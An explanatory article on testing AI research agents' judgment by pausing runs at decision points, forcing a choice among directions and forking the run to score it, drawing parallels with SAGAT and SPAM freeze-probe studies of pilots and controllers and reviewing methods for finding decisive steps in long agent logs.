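# Forced-Choice Probes and Forked Runs as Tests of Research Judgment in AI Agents

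## How research agents work and what it means to fork a run

A research agent is a language model that plans, writes and runs experiments through software tools over many steps, usually with nobody watching most of them. Given a question and a budget, it returns code, results and often a paper hours or days later. It makes the same kinds of choices as a human researcher, such as which hypothesis to test next, whether to trust a surprising number, and when to drop an idea. Its research judgment, which several authors prefer to call "taste", is how well it makes these choices. Judgment is hard to measure because the effect of a choice may not appear until long after the agent has made it.

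One way to measure research judgment is to stop a run where the agent has to choose what to do next, list two or more directions the work could take, and make the agent pick one. This question is called a *forced-choice probe*. The evaluator then *forks* the run, which means restarting it from the same point once for each direction, and checks whether the agent picked the one that turned out best.

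### One run, step by step

Suppose a software company receives thousands of bug reports, many of them about bugs that somebody has already reported. It wants a small model to predict whether two reports describe the same bug. The company gives a research agent 50,000 labelled pairs of reports, a starting model that gets 71% of pairs right, and 20 hours on one graphics processor (GPU). The final score will be the accuracy of the agent's last model on test pairs that the agent never sees.

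The agent starts from a *context*, the text that the language model reads before writing. At first, this contains the task description and a list of tools. The model writes a response, which might include some reasoning and then a tool call, such as a command to open the data file. The software around the model, its *scaffold*, runs the command and adds the output to the context. The model reads the longer context and writes its next response, and this repeats until the budget runs out or the agent declares itself finished.

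*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) gives a notation for an agent's run. At step k, the model receives a context C_k and writes a response G_k, and the environment returns a result R_k. The *trajectory* is the full record in order: C_1, G_1, R_1, G_2, R_2 and so on to the last result. This definition assumes that the scaffold never shortens the context. Scaffolds for longer projects often replace older text with a summary, so the agent's context at hour fifteen contains less than the trajectory up to that point. This difference matters when someone tries to restart the run.

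In the bug-report project, the agent spends six GPU-hours on routine work. It fixes the data format and tries a few training settings, and accuracy on its own validation data rises to 74% and then stalls. While reading through some errors, it notices that a few of the labels look wrong. It has fourteen hours left, which it could use to correct labels or to train a larger model on the labels as they are. It chooses the larger model, works on it until the budget runs out, and submits a model that scores 78%.

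Real projects follow the same pattern on a much larger scale. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central question of an unpublished conference paper, a virtual machine with open web access, GPU credits, $3,000 of model usage and six days. The original paper's authors gave the final grade. The choices an agent makes in such a run are easy to miss afterwards. *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an illustrative overnight run of 46 experiments, in which the agent narrows six model families to two and adopts a scoring threshold that rejects partially correct answers. Anyone interpreting the findings needs to know about both choices, but they are recorded somewhere in hours of transcript. All twelve researchers and engineers interviewed for the paper had trouble recovering what their agents had decided and why.

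### Choice, implementation and luck in one number

Nobody can tell from the 78% whether the larger model was a good choice. Perhaps the labels were the real obstacle, and correcting them would have brought 81%. Or perhaps the larger model was the right idea, but the agent left in a setting from the small model that cut off every report after 200 words, and would have reached 85% without that mistake. Chance also affects the score, since training starts from random numbers and the same work done again might end at 75% or at 84%. An agent that chose badly can therefore still get a good score from a lucky training run.

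Whether an agent succeeds at a task often depends on chance. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 trajectories on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent repairs a fault in real software, and ran each agent ten times. One of their agents solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. Given five attempts, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once but only 15.5% all five times. So on roughly 37% of tasks, the same agent with the same instructions would both succeed and fail within five attempts. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes the model write the most likely next word every time, did not remove the variation. Pairs of runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text. These were programming tasks with a pass-or-fail result, and a research run also includes the randomness of training.

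Implementation skill is easier to control for. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) splits the work between two agents. The model under test, the Researcher, only describes experiments and interprets results, while a Coder, the same one for every Researcher, writes and runs the programs. A gap between two Researchers is therefore very unlikely to come from their own coding skill. But the final score still combines the effects of everything the Researcher decided over as much as 40 GPU-hours, so it does not show whether a particular decision, such as the one at hour six, was good.

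### What people know about agents' judgment so far

OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. High-level planning makes up a minimal share of the text its coding agents produce, and more than half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention. But the same document sets March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher, and a laboratory that plans to hand over more of these choices would want to know how well the agent makes them.

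Kirgis and colleagues report two runs in full, both with agents running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents handled the engineering without help, debugging GPU machines and running hundreds of experiments, but the original authors rejected both papers, with grades of 2 and 1 out of 6. The problems came after the opening hypotheses, which were fine and resembled the authors' own early ideas. One agent had planned to compare three methods over about 42 hours, but it tried the first, saw some basic positive results, and stopped exploring after five hours. The other tested six approaches on small or artificial data, discarded them all within fourteen hours, and spent the remaining days documenting a negative result. David Africa, one of the graders, observed that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one." A rerun of one project with a different model and scaffold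 went similarly.

The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The core team also discloses that some of its members were already known as sceptics about runaway AI self-improvement. *TasteVal*, which is newer, reports more favourable results. Its best model, Claude Opus 5.5, did better than the best human expert on each task, with a compute multiplier of 2.3, meaning that the experts needed about 2.3 times as much GPU time to reach an equal score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). A better model explains only part of the contrast, because Opus 4.8, which produced the two rejected papers, scored 0.84 on the same scale, a result statistically hard to distinguish from the experts'.

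The kind of task probably explains more. Jaffe and Sherburn give the Researcher a fixed problem and a reliable validation score after each experiment. When they withheld the scoring rule on four of their tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop could be noise. An agent that chooses well when every experiment returns a reliable score may choose badly when it has to decide for itself what counts as progress.

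Neither study isolates a single choice. Kirgis and colleagues concluded from the logs that their agents settled too early. This is plausible, but nobody went back to hour five and made the agent continue with the other two methods. The coauthors disagree on whether the agents showed poor judgment, lacked creativity or failed to let go of a first conclusion. The abandoned methods might also have failed, and the only way to find out is to run them.

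### Forking the bug-report project

At hour six, with accuracy stuck at 74%, the bug-report agent is at a *decision point*, a moment when several directions are open and the choice among them changes the expected result. A *direction* is a course of action, such as "correct the labels", that usually takes many tool calls to carry out. The *prefix* is the part of the trajectory before the decision point.

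The prefix is only a record. To restart the work, the evaluator needs the *saved state*, which consists of the files, the running processes, the agent's context at that moment, and the fourteen hours of remaining budget. People might overlook the context. *Planarian* (2026) describes a system for managing agent state, with a rollback operation that returns the environment to an earlier point while the agent keeps its memory of failed attempts. This is sensible for an agent at work, but it would invalidate a test, because an agent that remembers how the larger model turned out is no longer choosing under the same conditions.

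The evaluator makes two copies of the saved state and starts one on the labels and the other on the larger model. The decision point is called a *fork*, and each path that follows it is a *branch*. A *rollout* is one execution of a branch, either to its end or to a fixed cut-off. The agent that does the fourteen hours of work in each rollout, together with its settings, is the *continuation policy*. This agent may be the one that answered the question or a different one.

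Because rollouts vary, one per branch tells us little. Suppose the evaluator runs four of each, with these invented results:

| Direction | Final accuracy in four rollouts (%) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the labels | 79, 82, 80, 83 | 81 |
| Train a larger model | 78, 75, 84, 75 | 78 |

The averages are estimates of the *branch value*, the quantity on which the whole method rests:

Q(s, d) = the expected final result when direction d is taken in state s and a stated continuation policy finishes the run.

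"Expected" means the average over infinitely many rollouts, which four rollouts roughly approximate. This definition of value comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn from rewards. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to coding agents, defining Q as the expected final reward after an agent takes action a in state s and then follows a given policy π. A research direction is longer and vaguer than the single tool call that counts as an action in that paper, so more of its value depends on who carries it out.

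This is why the definition of branch value requires a stated continuation policy. Suppose a stronger programmer takes over the bug-report project at hour six and spots the setting that cuts reports short. Its rollouts now average 85% for the larger model and 82% for corrected labels. The larger model is now the better choice, even though the state and the available directions are the same. Correcting the labels was the right choice for an agent that would have mishandled the larger model.

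### The method in five steps

1. Save the state. The evaluator pauses the run just before the agent commits itself and stores everything that a restart needs.
2. List the directions. The evaluator writes down two or more courses of action that are really open at that point, in wording that does not give away the better one.
3. Ask for a choice. The agent sees the task, the work so far and the list, and picks one direction. It sees nothing of what comes after the pause.
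4. Run every direction, including the ones the agent turned down. Each gets several rollouts with the same continuation policy and the same remaining budget. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, follows a similar rule with proposed experiments, where a separate executor attempts even those that the agent ranked last.
5. Score the choice. The simplest score counts the answer as right if the agent picked the direction with the highest branch value. A finer one is *regret*, the value of the best direction minus the value of the chosen one. With the original agent finishing both branches, choosing the larger model costs 81 − 78 = 3 points of regret.

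Regret is small when an agent picks the worse of two nearly equal directions. But regret at a single fork is not enough to judge the agent's decision, because it can depend on facts the agent hadn't seen. The number of wrong labels among the 50,000 is fixed in the saved state and affects the values of both branches, but the agent had looked at only a handful of labels. A careful human who had seen the same handful might also have chosen the larger model. Low regret across many forks is better evidence of good judgment than a right answer at one.

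The five steps describe a *live fork*, in which the evaluator restores a saved state and runs each direction anew. Eight rollouts of fourteen hours take 112 GPU-hours to score one answer about a project that had a budget of 20. A *mined fork* uses runs that already exist. The evaluator searches an archive for, say, two attempts at one task that proceeded similarly up to some point and then took different directions, asks the agent to choose between those directions, and uses the recorded results as the answer key. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) obtained many of the 502 questions in *The Tasteful Agent* this way. This takes little new work or compute beyond preparing and asking the questions, but the evaluator is limited to the directions earlier agents happened to take, often with a single recorded result for each. If the bug-report archive held one run per direction, drawn at random from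 the eight in the table, the larger model would come out ahead in 4 of the 16 possible pairings, and in those cases the answer key would be wrong.

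## The freeze-probe method in research on human operators

Since the late 1980s, researchers have stopped pilots in the middle of simulated tasks to question them. The best-known procedure is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which the engineer Mica Endsley developed and first used mainly in simulations of fighter aircraft. An experimenter freezes the simulator without warning, blanks the displays, and asks the pilot what is going on. A *freeze probe* is a question that an evaluator asks during such a stop and scores against the facts. Pausing an AI agent to question it raises many of the same problems that researchers have debated about this method for nearly four decades.

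### Three levels of awareness

Situation awareness means, roughly, knowing what is going on in a changing situation. Endsley divides it into three levels. Suppose an air traffic controller has two airliners on her screen. At Level 1, *perception*, she reads that both are flying at 31,000 feet and sees their headings. At Level 2, *comprehension*, she understands that their courses cross. At Level 3, *projection*, she expects them to pass too close to each other in about four minutes unless one climbs. She might get every altitude right and still miss the conflict, which is why SAGAT has questions at all three levels.

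This is the most influential account of situation awareness, but some researchers dispute it. In *Measuring Situation Awareness*, Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026) combined 14 systematic reviews and noted that the field has no universally accepted definition of situation awareness. Some critics think the three levels oversimplify processes that overlap in practice. The dispute matters less for a freeze probe than for most other measures, because the probe tests whether the pilot knows the fuel level, whatever we call that knowledge.

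### Running and scoring a freeze

Endsley describes the procedure in her chapter of a conference volume, *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (Garland and Endsley, 1995). Most of the work comes before anyone enters the simulator. The experimenter analyses the task in detail, lists everything the operator needs to know to do it, and turns the list into questions. The operators then practise, usually with three to five stops, until they are comfortable with the format.

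Experimenters stop the simulation at random moments during a trial. When they tied stops to particular events or times, operators worked out the pattern and could prepare. By an informal rule, they don't stop it in the first three to five minutes, while the operator is still building a picture of the situation, and they leave at least a minute between stops. At each stop, the operator answers a random selection from the full set of questions without seeing the displays and with no penalty for guessing. The simulation resumes after a fixed time, even if the operator hasn't answered every question.

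Meanwhile, the simulator's computer records the true values. An answer counts as correct if it falls within a set tolerance of the truth, for example within 10 mph of the actual groundspeed. An unanswered question counts as wrong. Some Level 2 and Level 3 questions have no matching variable in the computer, so the answer key for those comes from an experienced observer with access to all the information. Endsley suggests collecting 30 to 60 answers to each question for each design being compared.

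Collier and Follesø, in the same volume, describe a version for nuclear control rooms. It asks about the recent past, present and near future of 35 quantities, such as the water level in a pressurised tank, for a total of 105 questions. For the future, the operator predicts whether the level will rise, fall or stay the same over the next few minutes, and the experimenters check the prediction against the simulator's log. They count false alarms as well as hits, because an operator who always reported a change would catch every real one. The same precaution would help with research agents, because an agent that always recommends abandoning the current approach will look very good at spotting dead ends if the evaluator only tests it on dead ends.

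### Does the stop change the thing it measures?

The most common worry about SAGAT is that stopping a pilot to answer questions may improve or worsen their flying afterwards. In *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995), Endsley reported two experiments on the technique and concluded that it was not intrusive. Performance did not suffer from as many as three stops in a 15-minute trial, or from stops as long as two minutes.

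But pilots who know that a stop might come could change their behaviour even in trials without one, for instance by memorising instrument readings that they would normally just glance at. Endsley's chapter reports an experiment on this. Six experienced former military fighter pilots flew a simulated mission against four computer-controlled aircraft, with the aim of shooting down as many as possible and surviving. Each pilot flew fifteen trials, five in each of three conditions:

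- The pilot expected no stop, and none came.
- The pilot knew that a stop was possible, but none came.
- The pilot knew that a stop was possible, and the simulator froze once, at a random point, for two minutes.

The number of kills was almost identical in all three conditions (p = 0.86). Pilots died slightly more often when they expected a stop that never came, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.22). Afterwards, they said the warning had been irrelevant.

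This is decent evidence against a large effect, but it can't rule out a modest one. Only six people took part, and the statistical test treats their 90 trials as independent. Kills and losses are also coarse measures, and a pilot could change where he looks without changing either.

Another concern is that the pilot has to answer from memory while the displays are off, so a wrong answer might mean that he never knew the fuel level or that he knew it and forgot. In the first of her two experiments, Endsley found no sign of memory decay in stops as long as five minutes. Moens and colleagues also report a meta-analysis that found no support for a link between SAGAT scores and working memory, though a test that mainly measured memory should show one.

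These findings leave the question open, because people also respond to things they can't report. *Measuring Driver Perception*, a study of eye-tracking in cars, objects that freeze probes measure recollection instead of awareness and so miss whatever a driver takes in without being conscious of it. A driver may slow down for a cyclist and be unable to mention the cyclist a moment later, and shorter stops wouldn't fix this.

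People can also learn from the questions what to attend to. If every stop includes a question about fuel, pilots will watch the fuel gauge, and their apparent gain in awareness may just be attention taken from somewhere else. Endsley recommends drawing the questions at random from a set that covers the whole task, so that pilots can prepare only by doing the job properly. She also advises against asking only about what matters most at the moment of the stop, because the questions would then direct the pilot's attention when the simulation resumes. This seems right to me, but it only works if the experimenter has many other questions to hide the important one.

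### Leaving the displays on

The psychologist Francis Durso and his colleagues developed an alternative, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), in which the task continues and the displays stay on while the operator is asked questions one at a time. The operator can put off a question until a convenient moment. Because the answer is usually on the screen, the experimenter measures how long the operator takes to answer as well as whether the answer is correct.

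SPAM rests on a different idea of awareness. According to *Situation Presence Assessment Method (SPAM)*, a description of the technique, awareness may simply involve knowing where to find information when it is needed. A good controller doesn't have to remember an aircraft's altitude if she can look straight at the right label. On this view, blanking the screen takes away some of the information she knows how to use.

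Durso, Hackworth and colleagues (1999), in *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance*, used both techniques on air traffic control instructors handling simulated traffic. They also asked the instructors to rate their own awareness, and they planted errors in the scenarios to see who would notice. They then tested which of these measures predicted how well the instructors controlled the traffic, as judged partly by an expert who watched them work.

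A slow answer in SPAM is hard to interpret, because the controller may not have known where to look or may have been busy. SPAM's defenders reply that finding information quickly is the skill they want to measure, but workload still affects the timing. Controllers can also postpone a question, so their answers come disproportionately from quiet moments, when awareness is easiest to maintain.

### Endsley's comparison of the two techniques

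Endsley (2019), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, compared SAGAT and SPAM across the published literature. One of her main measures was sensitivity, the percentage of studies in which a technique detected a difference that the researchers had reason to expect, for example between novices and experts. Moens and colleagues give these results:

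| | SAGAT | SPAM |
|---|---|---|
| Studies that detected the expected difference | 85.5% of 152 | 64% |
| Studies that found harm to performance or workload | 0 of 11 | 6 of 15 |

SAGAT's sensitivity rose to 94% in the 64 studies that used it as Endsley intended. A study needed an adequate sample size to be in that group. Larger samples make real differences easier to detect, so some of the rise may come from sample size rather than from how the experimenters ran the freezes. Both techniques predicted performance.

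In *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) criticized the part of Endsley's analysis that links awareness to performance. They argued that Endsley used statistical significance to select and score the published results, which makes effects look larger than they are. Suppose the true correlation between awareness and performance is 0.2, and many research groups each test it on 30 people. With so few people, a correlation has to reach about 0.36 to count as significant. Averaging only the significant positive results will therefore give a figure above 0.36, nearly double the true correlation, however many studies there are.

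The critique concerns performance, but the two rows of the table need similar caution. Both count studies by whether they found an effect and ignore its size, so eleven small studies that found no harm from freezing are weaker evidence than a count of zero makes them appear. Endsley also invented one of the two techniques she compared. None of this shows that SAGAT is worse than SPAM, and a gap as wide as 85.5% to 64% may well remain after a better analysis, but I would not put much weight on the exact figures.

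Her conclusions have still largely held up in the field. Moens and colleagues say SAGAT may be recommended as current best practice because it has the most extensive evidence of validity among the 38 tools they identified. They describe the evidence on intrusiveness as inconsistent. Some of the reviews they cover found that freezes do no harm, another found SAGAT intrusive, and a study from the construction industry found SPAM less intrusive than SAGAT. There is also little evidence that SAGAT gives consistent scores on repeated use.

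### What changes when the operator is an AI agent

Much of the argument about whether the interruption is harmless exists because a pilot can't be copied. An evaluator can copy an agent's context, add a question to the copy, record the answer and delete the copy. The original run continues without any trace of the question, so the evaluator doesn't need to show that the interruption was harmless. The evaluator can also question fifty copies from the same point in the run to see how often the answer changes, whereas a pilot who has answered once is no longer in the same position. This doesn't reduce the number of different situations a test needs, because all fifty answers are about the same one.

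The advantage disappears if the evaluator puts the question into the original run. An agent is then probably easier to disturb than a pilot, because the question stays in its context word for word and the model processes it again at every later step. In the bug-report project, asking at hour six whether the labels are reliable might prompt the agent to correct them.

Memory also matters less, because the agent answers with its context in front of it, which is closer to SPAM than to SAGAT. If it has read that accuracy stalled at 74%, that number is normally still in the context, unless the scaffold has replaced older text with a summary. In that case, the evaluator has to give the copy the shortened context the agent had at that point, because the full trajectory would include information the agent had lost. An agent can also fail to use a fact in its context, much as a controller can overlook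 an aircraft on her screen.

Cueing remains a problem when the question goes to a copy. The question can't redirect the original run, but it can affect the copy's answer. An agent that would never have thought of correcting the labels may recognise it as a good idea once it appears in a list. Endsley's remedy was to hide the important question among many others, but a forced-choice probe can't do this because it has to name the directions. The probe's timing is also a cue. SAGAT stops at random moments, most of them unremarkable, while a forced-choice probe comes at a decision point, which suggests that something important is at stake. An evaluator could weaken this cue by also stopping at routine steps. Using a copy also doesn't establish that an agent that knows it is answering a question will choose what it would otherwise have done.

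Sometimes the agent under test didn't do the earlier work and only reads a record of another agent's run. Endsley's chapter mentions a similar study of human operators, in which researchers filmed events in a nuclear control room, played the tapes to people who had not been there, and paused to ask SAGAT questions. She remarks that nobody knew how the awareness of someone watching compares with that of someone doing the job. The same doubt applies to an agent that takes over another agent's prefix.

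The largest difference between SAGAT and a forced-choice probe is how the evaluator gets the correct answer. The simulator already stores the answer to a SAGAT question about groundspeed, and the evaluator can answer even a Level 3 question about the next few minutes by letting the simulation continue. In a forced-choice probe, the agent must choose which of two futures would be better, and the original run will contain at most one of them. The evaluator has to run the branches, and even the 112 GPU-hours of rollouts in the bug-report project gave only an estimate. SAGAT's tolerance band has a rough equivalent in forced-choice probes, because the evaluator has no good reason to mark either choice wrong if the two directions differ by less than the uncertainty in their averages.

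A test of judgment also needs a standard to compare the agent with. Charles Billings, in his commentary in the Garland and Endsley volume, uses Richard Pew's distinction between ideal, attainable and actual awareness. Ideal awareness matches the real situation perfectly. Attainable awareness is the best that a perfect observer could reach with the information available, and Billings treats it as the benchmark for judging real people. Branch values correspond to the ideal, because they can depend on facts the agent hadn't seen. A fair test would use the attainable standard, perhaps by giving several experts the same prefix and seeing how often they find the better direction.

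Ordinary freeze probes are still useful alongside the forced choice because they can help explain a bad choice. Suppose the bug-report agent picks the larger model. The evaluator can ask another copy how many of the errors it read through had wrong labels. If the copy answers "about a third", which is correct, the agent had the relevant fact and still chose badly. If it answers "one or two", the agent missed the evidence before choosing. Research on people gives a reason to test awareness and judgment separately. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, reports only a moderate association between awareness and task performance, so an agent that passes every factual question may still be a poor judge of what to do next.

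## Which steps in a long run are real decisions

A forced-choice probe requires a step where the agent has something to decide, and most steps in a long run involve no real decision. In the bug-report project, the agent makes hundreds of tool calls before hour six, and nearly all of them open files, fix errors or wait for training to finish. A researcher whom Suh and colleagues interviewed called the exceptions "forks in the road", where the agent could have made five different decisions and picked one without telling him.

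### Three conditions

A step is a *genuine decision point* if it meets three conditions:

1. The agent could plausibly have gone more than one way.
2. The ways differ in substance and not only in wording.
3. Their branch values differ.

An evaluator can measure the first condition by copying the saved state and letting the copies run for a while. Suppose that at hour six, 14 of 20 copies start on a larger model and 6 start correcting labels. The estimates of P(d | s), the probability that the agent takes direction d from state s, are then 0.7 and 0.3. Under the second condition, copies that describe the same plan in different words count as taking the same direction. For the third, the evaluator has to choose a margin, such as one point of accuracy, because two averages are almost never exactly equal. The invented branch values of 81 and 78 differ by three points, which is more than that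 margin.

The value of a branch depends on the policy that continues the run, so the same step can be a real decision for one agent and not for another. Confirming the third condition requires running the branches, so most methods for finding decision points look for signs that are easier to check.

### Cases that strain the definition

Some choices are easy to undo. The agent might start on the larger model, see no gain after an hour, and turn to the labels. Both branches then contain much the same work and differ mainly by the lost hour. The third condition handles this case correctly, because a choice that loses only an hour is hardly a real decision.

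But a gap can also be small because the agent abandoned the direction it was given. If it drifts back to the larger model in nine of ten rollouts of the labels branch, the evaluator has barely tested correcting the labels. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in the written reasoning of language models. They counted how many times they had to resample the text before a sentence's content stopped coming back, then measured how its absence affected the answer. They found that important planning statements were hard to remove, but that removing them had large effects. An evaluator of research agents should therefore report how many rollouts stayed with their direction. A second set of rollouts, with the agent held to its direction, would show how well the direction works when the agent follows it.

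An agent can also settle a choice gradually. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) studied answers from GPT-3.5, an older model. For each token (a word or part of a word), they estimated the chance that the model would draw an alternative that sharply changed its likely final answer. These chances are mostly small, but they accumulate. A 1% chance at each of 150 tokens leaves a 22% chance of reaching the end without such a change. Across their seven tasks, the average for that chance ranged from 13% to 33%.

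Something similar could happen in the bug-report project. Each setting the agent tunes between hours two and six might make it slightly more likely to keep working on models instead of data, until 19 of 20 copies choose the larger model. A probe at hour six would then come too late, but the evaluator can resample from earlier states and stop the run at the last state where both directions were still plausible. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) points out that a step with almost no direct effect can have a large total effect because it changes what the agent chooses later. For example, opening the file of misclassified pairs doesn't improve any model, but an agent that never opens it won't learn about the wrong labels.

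Two routes to the same experiment, such as "train a larger model" and "check memory use, then train a larger model", fail the second condition because they are one direction. The evaluator would do better to compare the experiments the copies have run a few hours later than the wording of their plans. Two routes count as different, however, if one of them reveals something on the way. An agent that cleans the data by reading it may notice the wrong labels, while an agent that cleans it with a script may not, even if both intend to train the same model afterwards.

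If the agent never considers correcting the labels, the first condition fails and the step is not a decision for that agent, however good the missing option is. Such steps still matter because failing to think of the right experiment is one of the main ways research goes wrong. This failure is different from choosing badly between known options, and a forced-choice probe can't detect it because the probe supplies the option. An evaluator can look for it by asking experts or other agents to propose directions from the same prefix. Resampling the agent gives only weak evidence that it would never have had the idea. If none of 20 copies corrects the labels, the true probability that a copy would do so could still be as high as 14%.

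The easiest decision to overlook is the decision not to stop. An agent that carries on with a failing approach makes no visible choice, so the log contains no step where it "decided" to continue. Chen, Chen and Luximon (2026), in *Toward Counterfactual Learning for Selective Re-Examination in Agentic Visual Search*, made this choice explicit in a simpler setting. Their models search a large photograph for a small detail, and at each decision state the record contains a verdict on whether to answer now or look again. Looking again is worthwhile if

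reward after looking again − reward after answering now − cost of the look > 0.

The dataset contains 8,827 such decisions, and the researchers worked out the consequences of both verdicts for 1,862 of them. Only 31.6% of the decisions to look again were worthwhile, while 93.8% of the decisions to answer were safe. The model that wrote the search records had seen the correct answer, and its searches nearly always ended with that answer. So in practice, a second look counted as worthwhile whenever answering immediately would have been wrong, which is a lenient standard for looking again.

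Chen and colleagues also had three raters check whether 120 decision states were real decisions. Without seeing the labels or the correct answers, the raters judged whether a candidate answer had formed, so that answering and searching further were both real options. They said yes in 89.2% of judgments. Their agreement was 0.65 on a statistic that is 0 at chance level and 1 when raters always agree. This is respectable, but the raters came from Chen and colleagues' own research group, and they checked only that two different options were open, which covers the first two conditions. In a separate check, raters saw both continuations and judged which one reached the correct answer, and 83.3% of those judgments matched the dataset's labels.

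A similar check for research agents would be harder, because raters would have to read hours of work to know which directions were open, and they couldn't judge the results of the branches from a photograph.

### Uncertainty about the next action

An agent that hesitates between two actions is probably facing some kind of choice. Evaluators usually measure hesitation by *entropy*, which is zero when the model gives all its probability to one option and rises as the probability spreads. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* includes a case study that forks a run at a high-entropy turn. An evaluator without access to the model's probabilities can resample the next action instead. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) defines *first-action consistency* as the share of resampled runs whose first action has the same type as the original's. The type covers only which tool the agent used, or whether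 it sent a message to the user. Correcting labels and training a larger model might both begin with a shell command, so first-action consistency could be perfect at the most important fork in the project.

Even a finer measure may point to the wrong steps. Li, Duan and colleagues (*From Uncertainty to Action*, 2026) took 1,864 runs by two agents on simulated phone apps, household tasks and online shopping. At every step except the last, they separately tried four kinds of message meant to help, such as a critique or a stronger model's next action, and let the agent finish the run each time. This gave about 82,000 continuations, so they could compare the steps where the agent was uncertain with the steps where help improved the result.

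The uncertainty at a step hardly matched how much a message there helped. On the phone-app tasks, 14 uncertainty measures together were moderately good at telling failed runs from successful ones. But within each failed run, the best measure's ranking of the steps had a median correlation of only +0.15 with the gain from one of the four kinds of message. Every measure ranked the steps in the wrong direction in at least a quarter of these runs. Still, the step that the best measure ranked first was the most helpful place to intervene more often than a random step was.

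The experiment measured the effect of advice, not of taking another direction. Each result also compares one continuation with one original run, so chance would weaken any correlation. Still, Chen and colleagues found much the same with a different measure. Their records include a rating of the risk that another look would change the answer. In a random pair of one worthwhile and one wasted second look, the worthwhile one has the higher risk rating about 54.5% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for guessing.

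### Resampling from a step

A more direct approach is to restart the model from many points and see where the results change. Bigelow and colleagues took one answer to a question and, at each token, listed the alternatives with at least a 5% probability. They generated 30 completions from each alternative and recorded the final answers. They then used a statistical model to look for sudden shifts in the distribution of answers along the text. In one trivia question, the correct actress remained the most likely answer until the 34th token, where the language model wrote the first name of a different actress. From then on, nearly every completion gave the wrong name.

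Such shifts are more common in some tasks than in others. Bigelow and colleagues tested 30 questions per task and found at least one shift in 63% of the questions about joining the last letters of names, but in none of those about tracking coin flips. Their method used about a million tokens per answer. *Forking Fast* (2026) pools results from neighbouring positions to find the forks just as accurately with about a quarter of the tokens.

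Single tokens are too small to be research decisions, and whole sentences are closer. For each sentence in a model's mathematical reasoning, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, generated 100 completions that included the sentence and 100 that restarted just before it. They applied the second condition by keeping only the restarted completions whose replacement sentence differed in meaning, as judged by a program that compares texts. They measured the sentence's importance as the distance between the two distributions of final answers. Sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step scored highest.

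Bogdan and colleagues also interrupted the model after each sentence and made it answer at once. By this measure, calculations appeared to matter most. A calculation does change the answer the model would give if stopped, but an earlier plan may have made that calculation almost inevitable. Freeze probes are likely to mislead a search for decisions in the same way, because the agent's answer will change most when a result arrives, which may be hours after the choice that produced it.

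Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) extended resampling to agents in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*. They took failed software repair attempts, rebuilt the state at intermediate steps, and restarted the agent from each one to estimate its probability of success. A large drop in that probability between two steps suggests that something important happened there.

This *prefix value*, V(s), is related to branch values by a simple formula:

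V(s) = the sum over all directions d of P(d | s) × Q(s, d).

At hour six, before the agent chooses, the expected result is 0.7 × 78 + 0.3 × 81 = 78.9. Choosing the larger model lowers it to 78, a fall of only 0.9 points, although the two options differ by 3. If the agent chose the larger model 95% of the time, the fall would be 0.15. A curve of prefix values therefore barely shows the mistakes that an agent makes almost every time. To find them, the evaluator has to make the agent take the option it usually rejects.

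### A model that reads the log

An evaluator can give the whole log to a language model and ask it to name the pivotal step, without running anything. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor, 2026) uses such a model to test customer-service agents. The model, called the *junction chooser*, reads a finished conversation, picks the customer's turn at which a different reply would most change the agent's behaviour, and writes a short justification. The system then restores the state before that turn and continues with a new customer reply.

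The researchers compared 12 complete conversations per task with 8 complete conversations and 4 branches. With the junction chooser alone, failures per 100,000 tokens rose from 13.6 to 15.1, but the number of tasks with at least one failure fell from 78 to 75. That number rose to 81 only when they also generated varied replies and picked the one least like the original. Branches save tokens wherever they start, because they reuse the earlier conversation, and none of the four variants tested branches at a random turn. The result is therefore weak evidence that the chooser finds pivotal moments. The chooser also looks for turns where the customer could act differently, so an evaluator of research agents would need to change the question it is given.

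A reader that knows how the run ended can also confuse a good decision with one that worked. *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026) uses a model to label each action of a search agent as critical, exploratory or noisy in light of the full run. Critical actions are those that form a coherent route to the answer, and the instructions exclude failed probes from them. These labels may be useful for training, but they can miss good decisions. A quick test that rules out a plausible idea can be excellent research, yet it would not count as critical.

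Much of the work on reading logs concerns failures. The researchers behind a benchmark called Who&When collected failed runs by teams of agents and labelled the agent and the step responsible. AgenTracer is a system for the same task. *FALAT* (2026) reports newer results on two sets of logs, one from automatically generated agent teams and one from teams that people designed by hand:

| | Correct agent | Correct step |
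|---|---|---|
| Automatically generated teams | 68.0% | 46.0% |
| Hand-designed teams | 73.0% | 29.1% |

The correct-step figures are 8.7 and 5.2 points above AgenTracer's. But the logs in the first row have at most ten steps, far fewer than research runs, so a random guess would be right at least a tenth of the time.

Even a perfect score might only show that a system agrees with the labels. Shen and colleagues asked four leading models to mark where failed software repairs went wrong, then restarted the agent around the marked steps. At 66% of these steps, the agent's probability of success didn't fall. Only 7 of 188 answers matched the decisive step found by restarting. Using the measured probabilities to choose the restart point raised expected success from 0.44 to 0.57, while restarting at the steps the models marked did not improve it.

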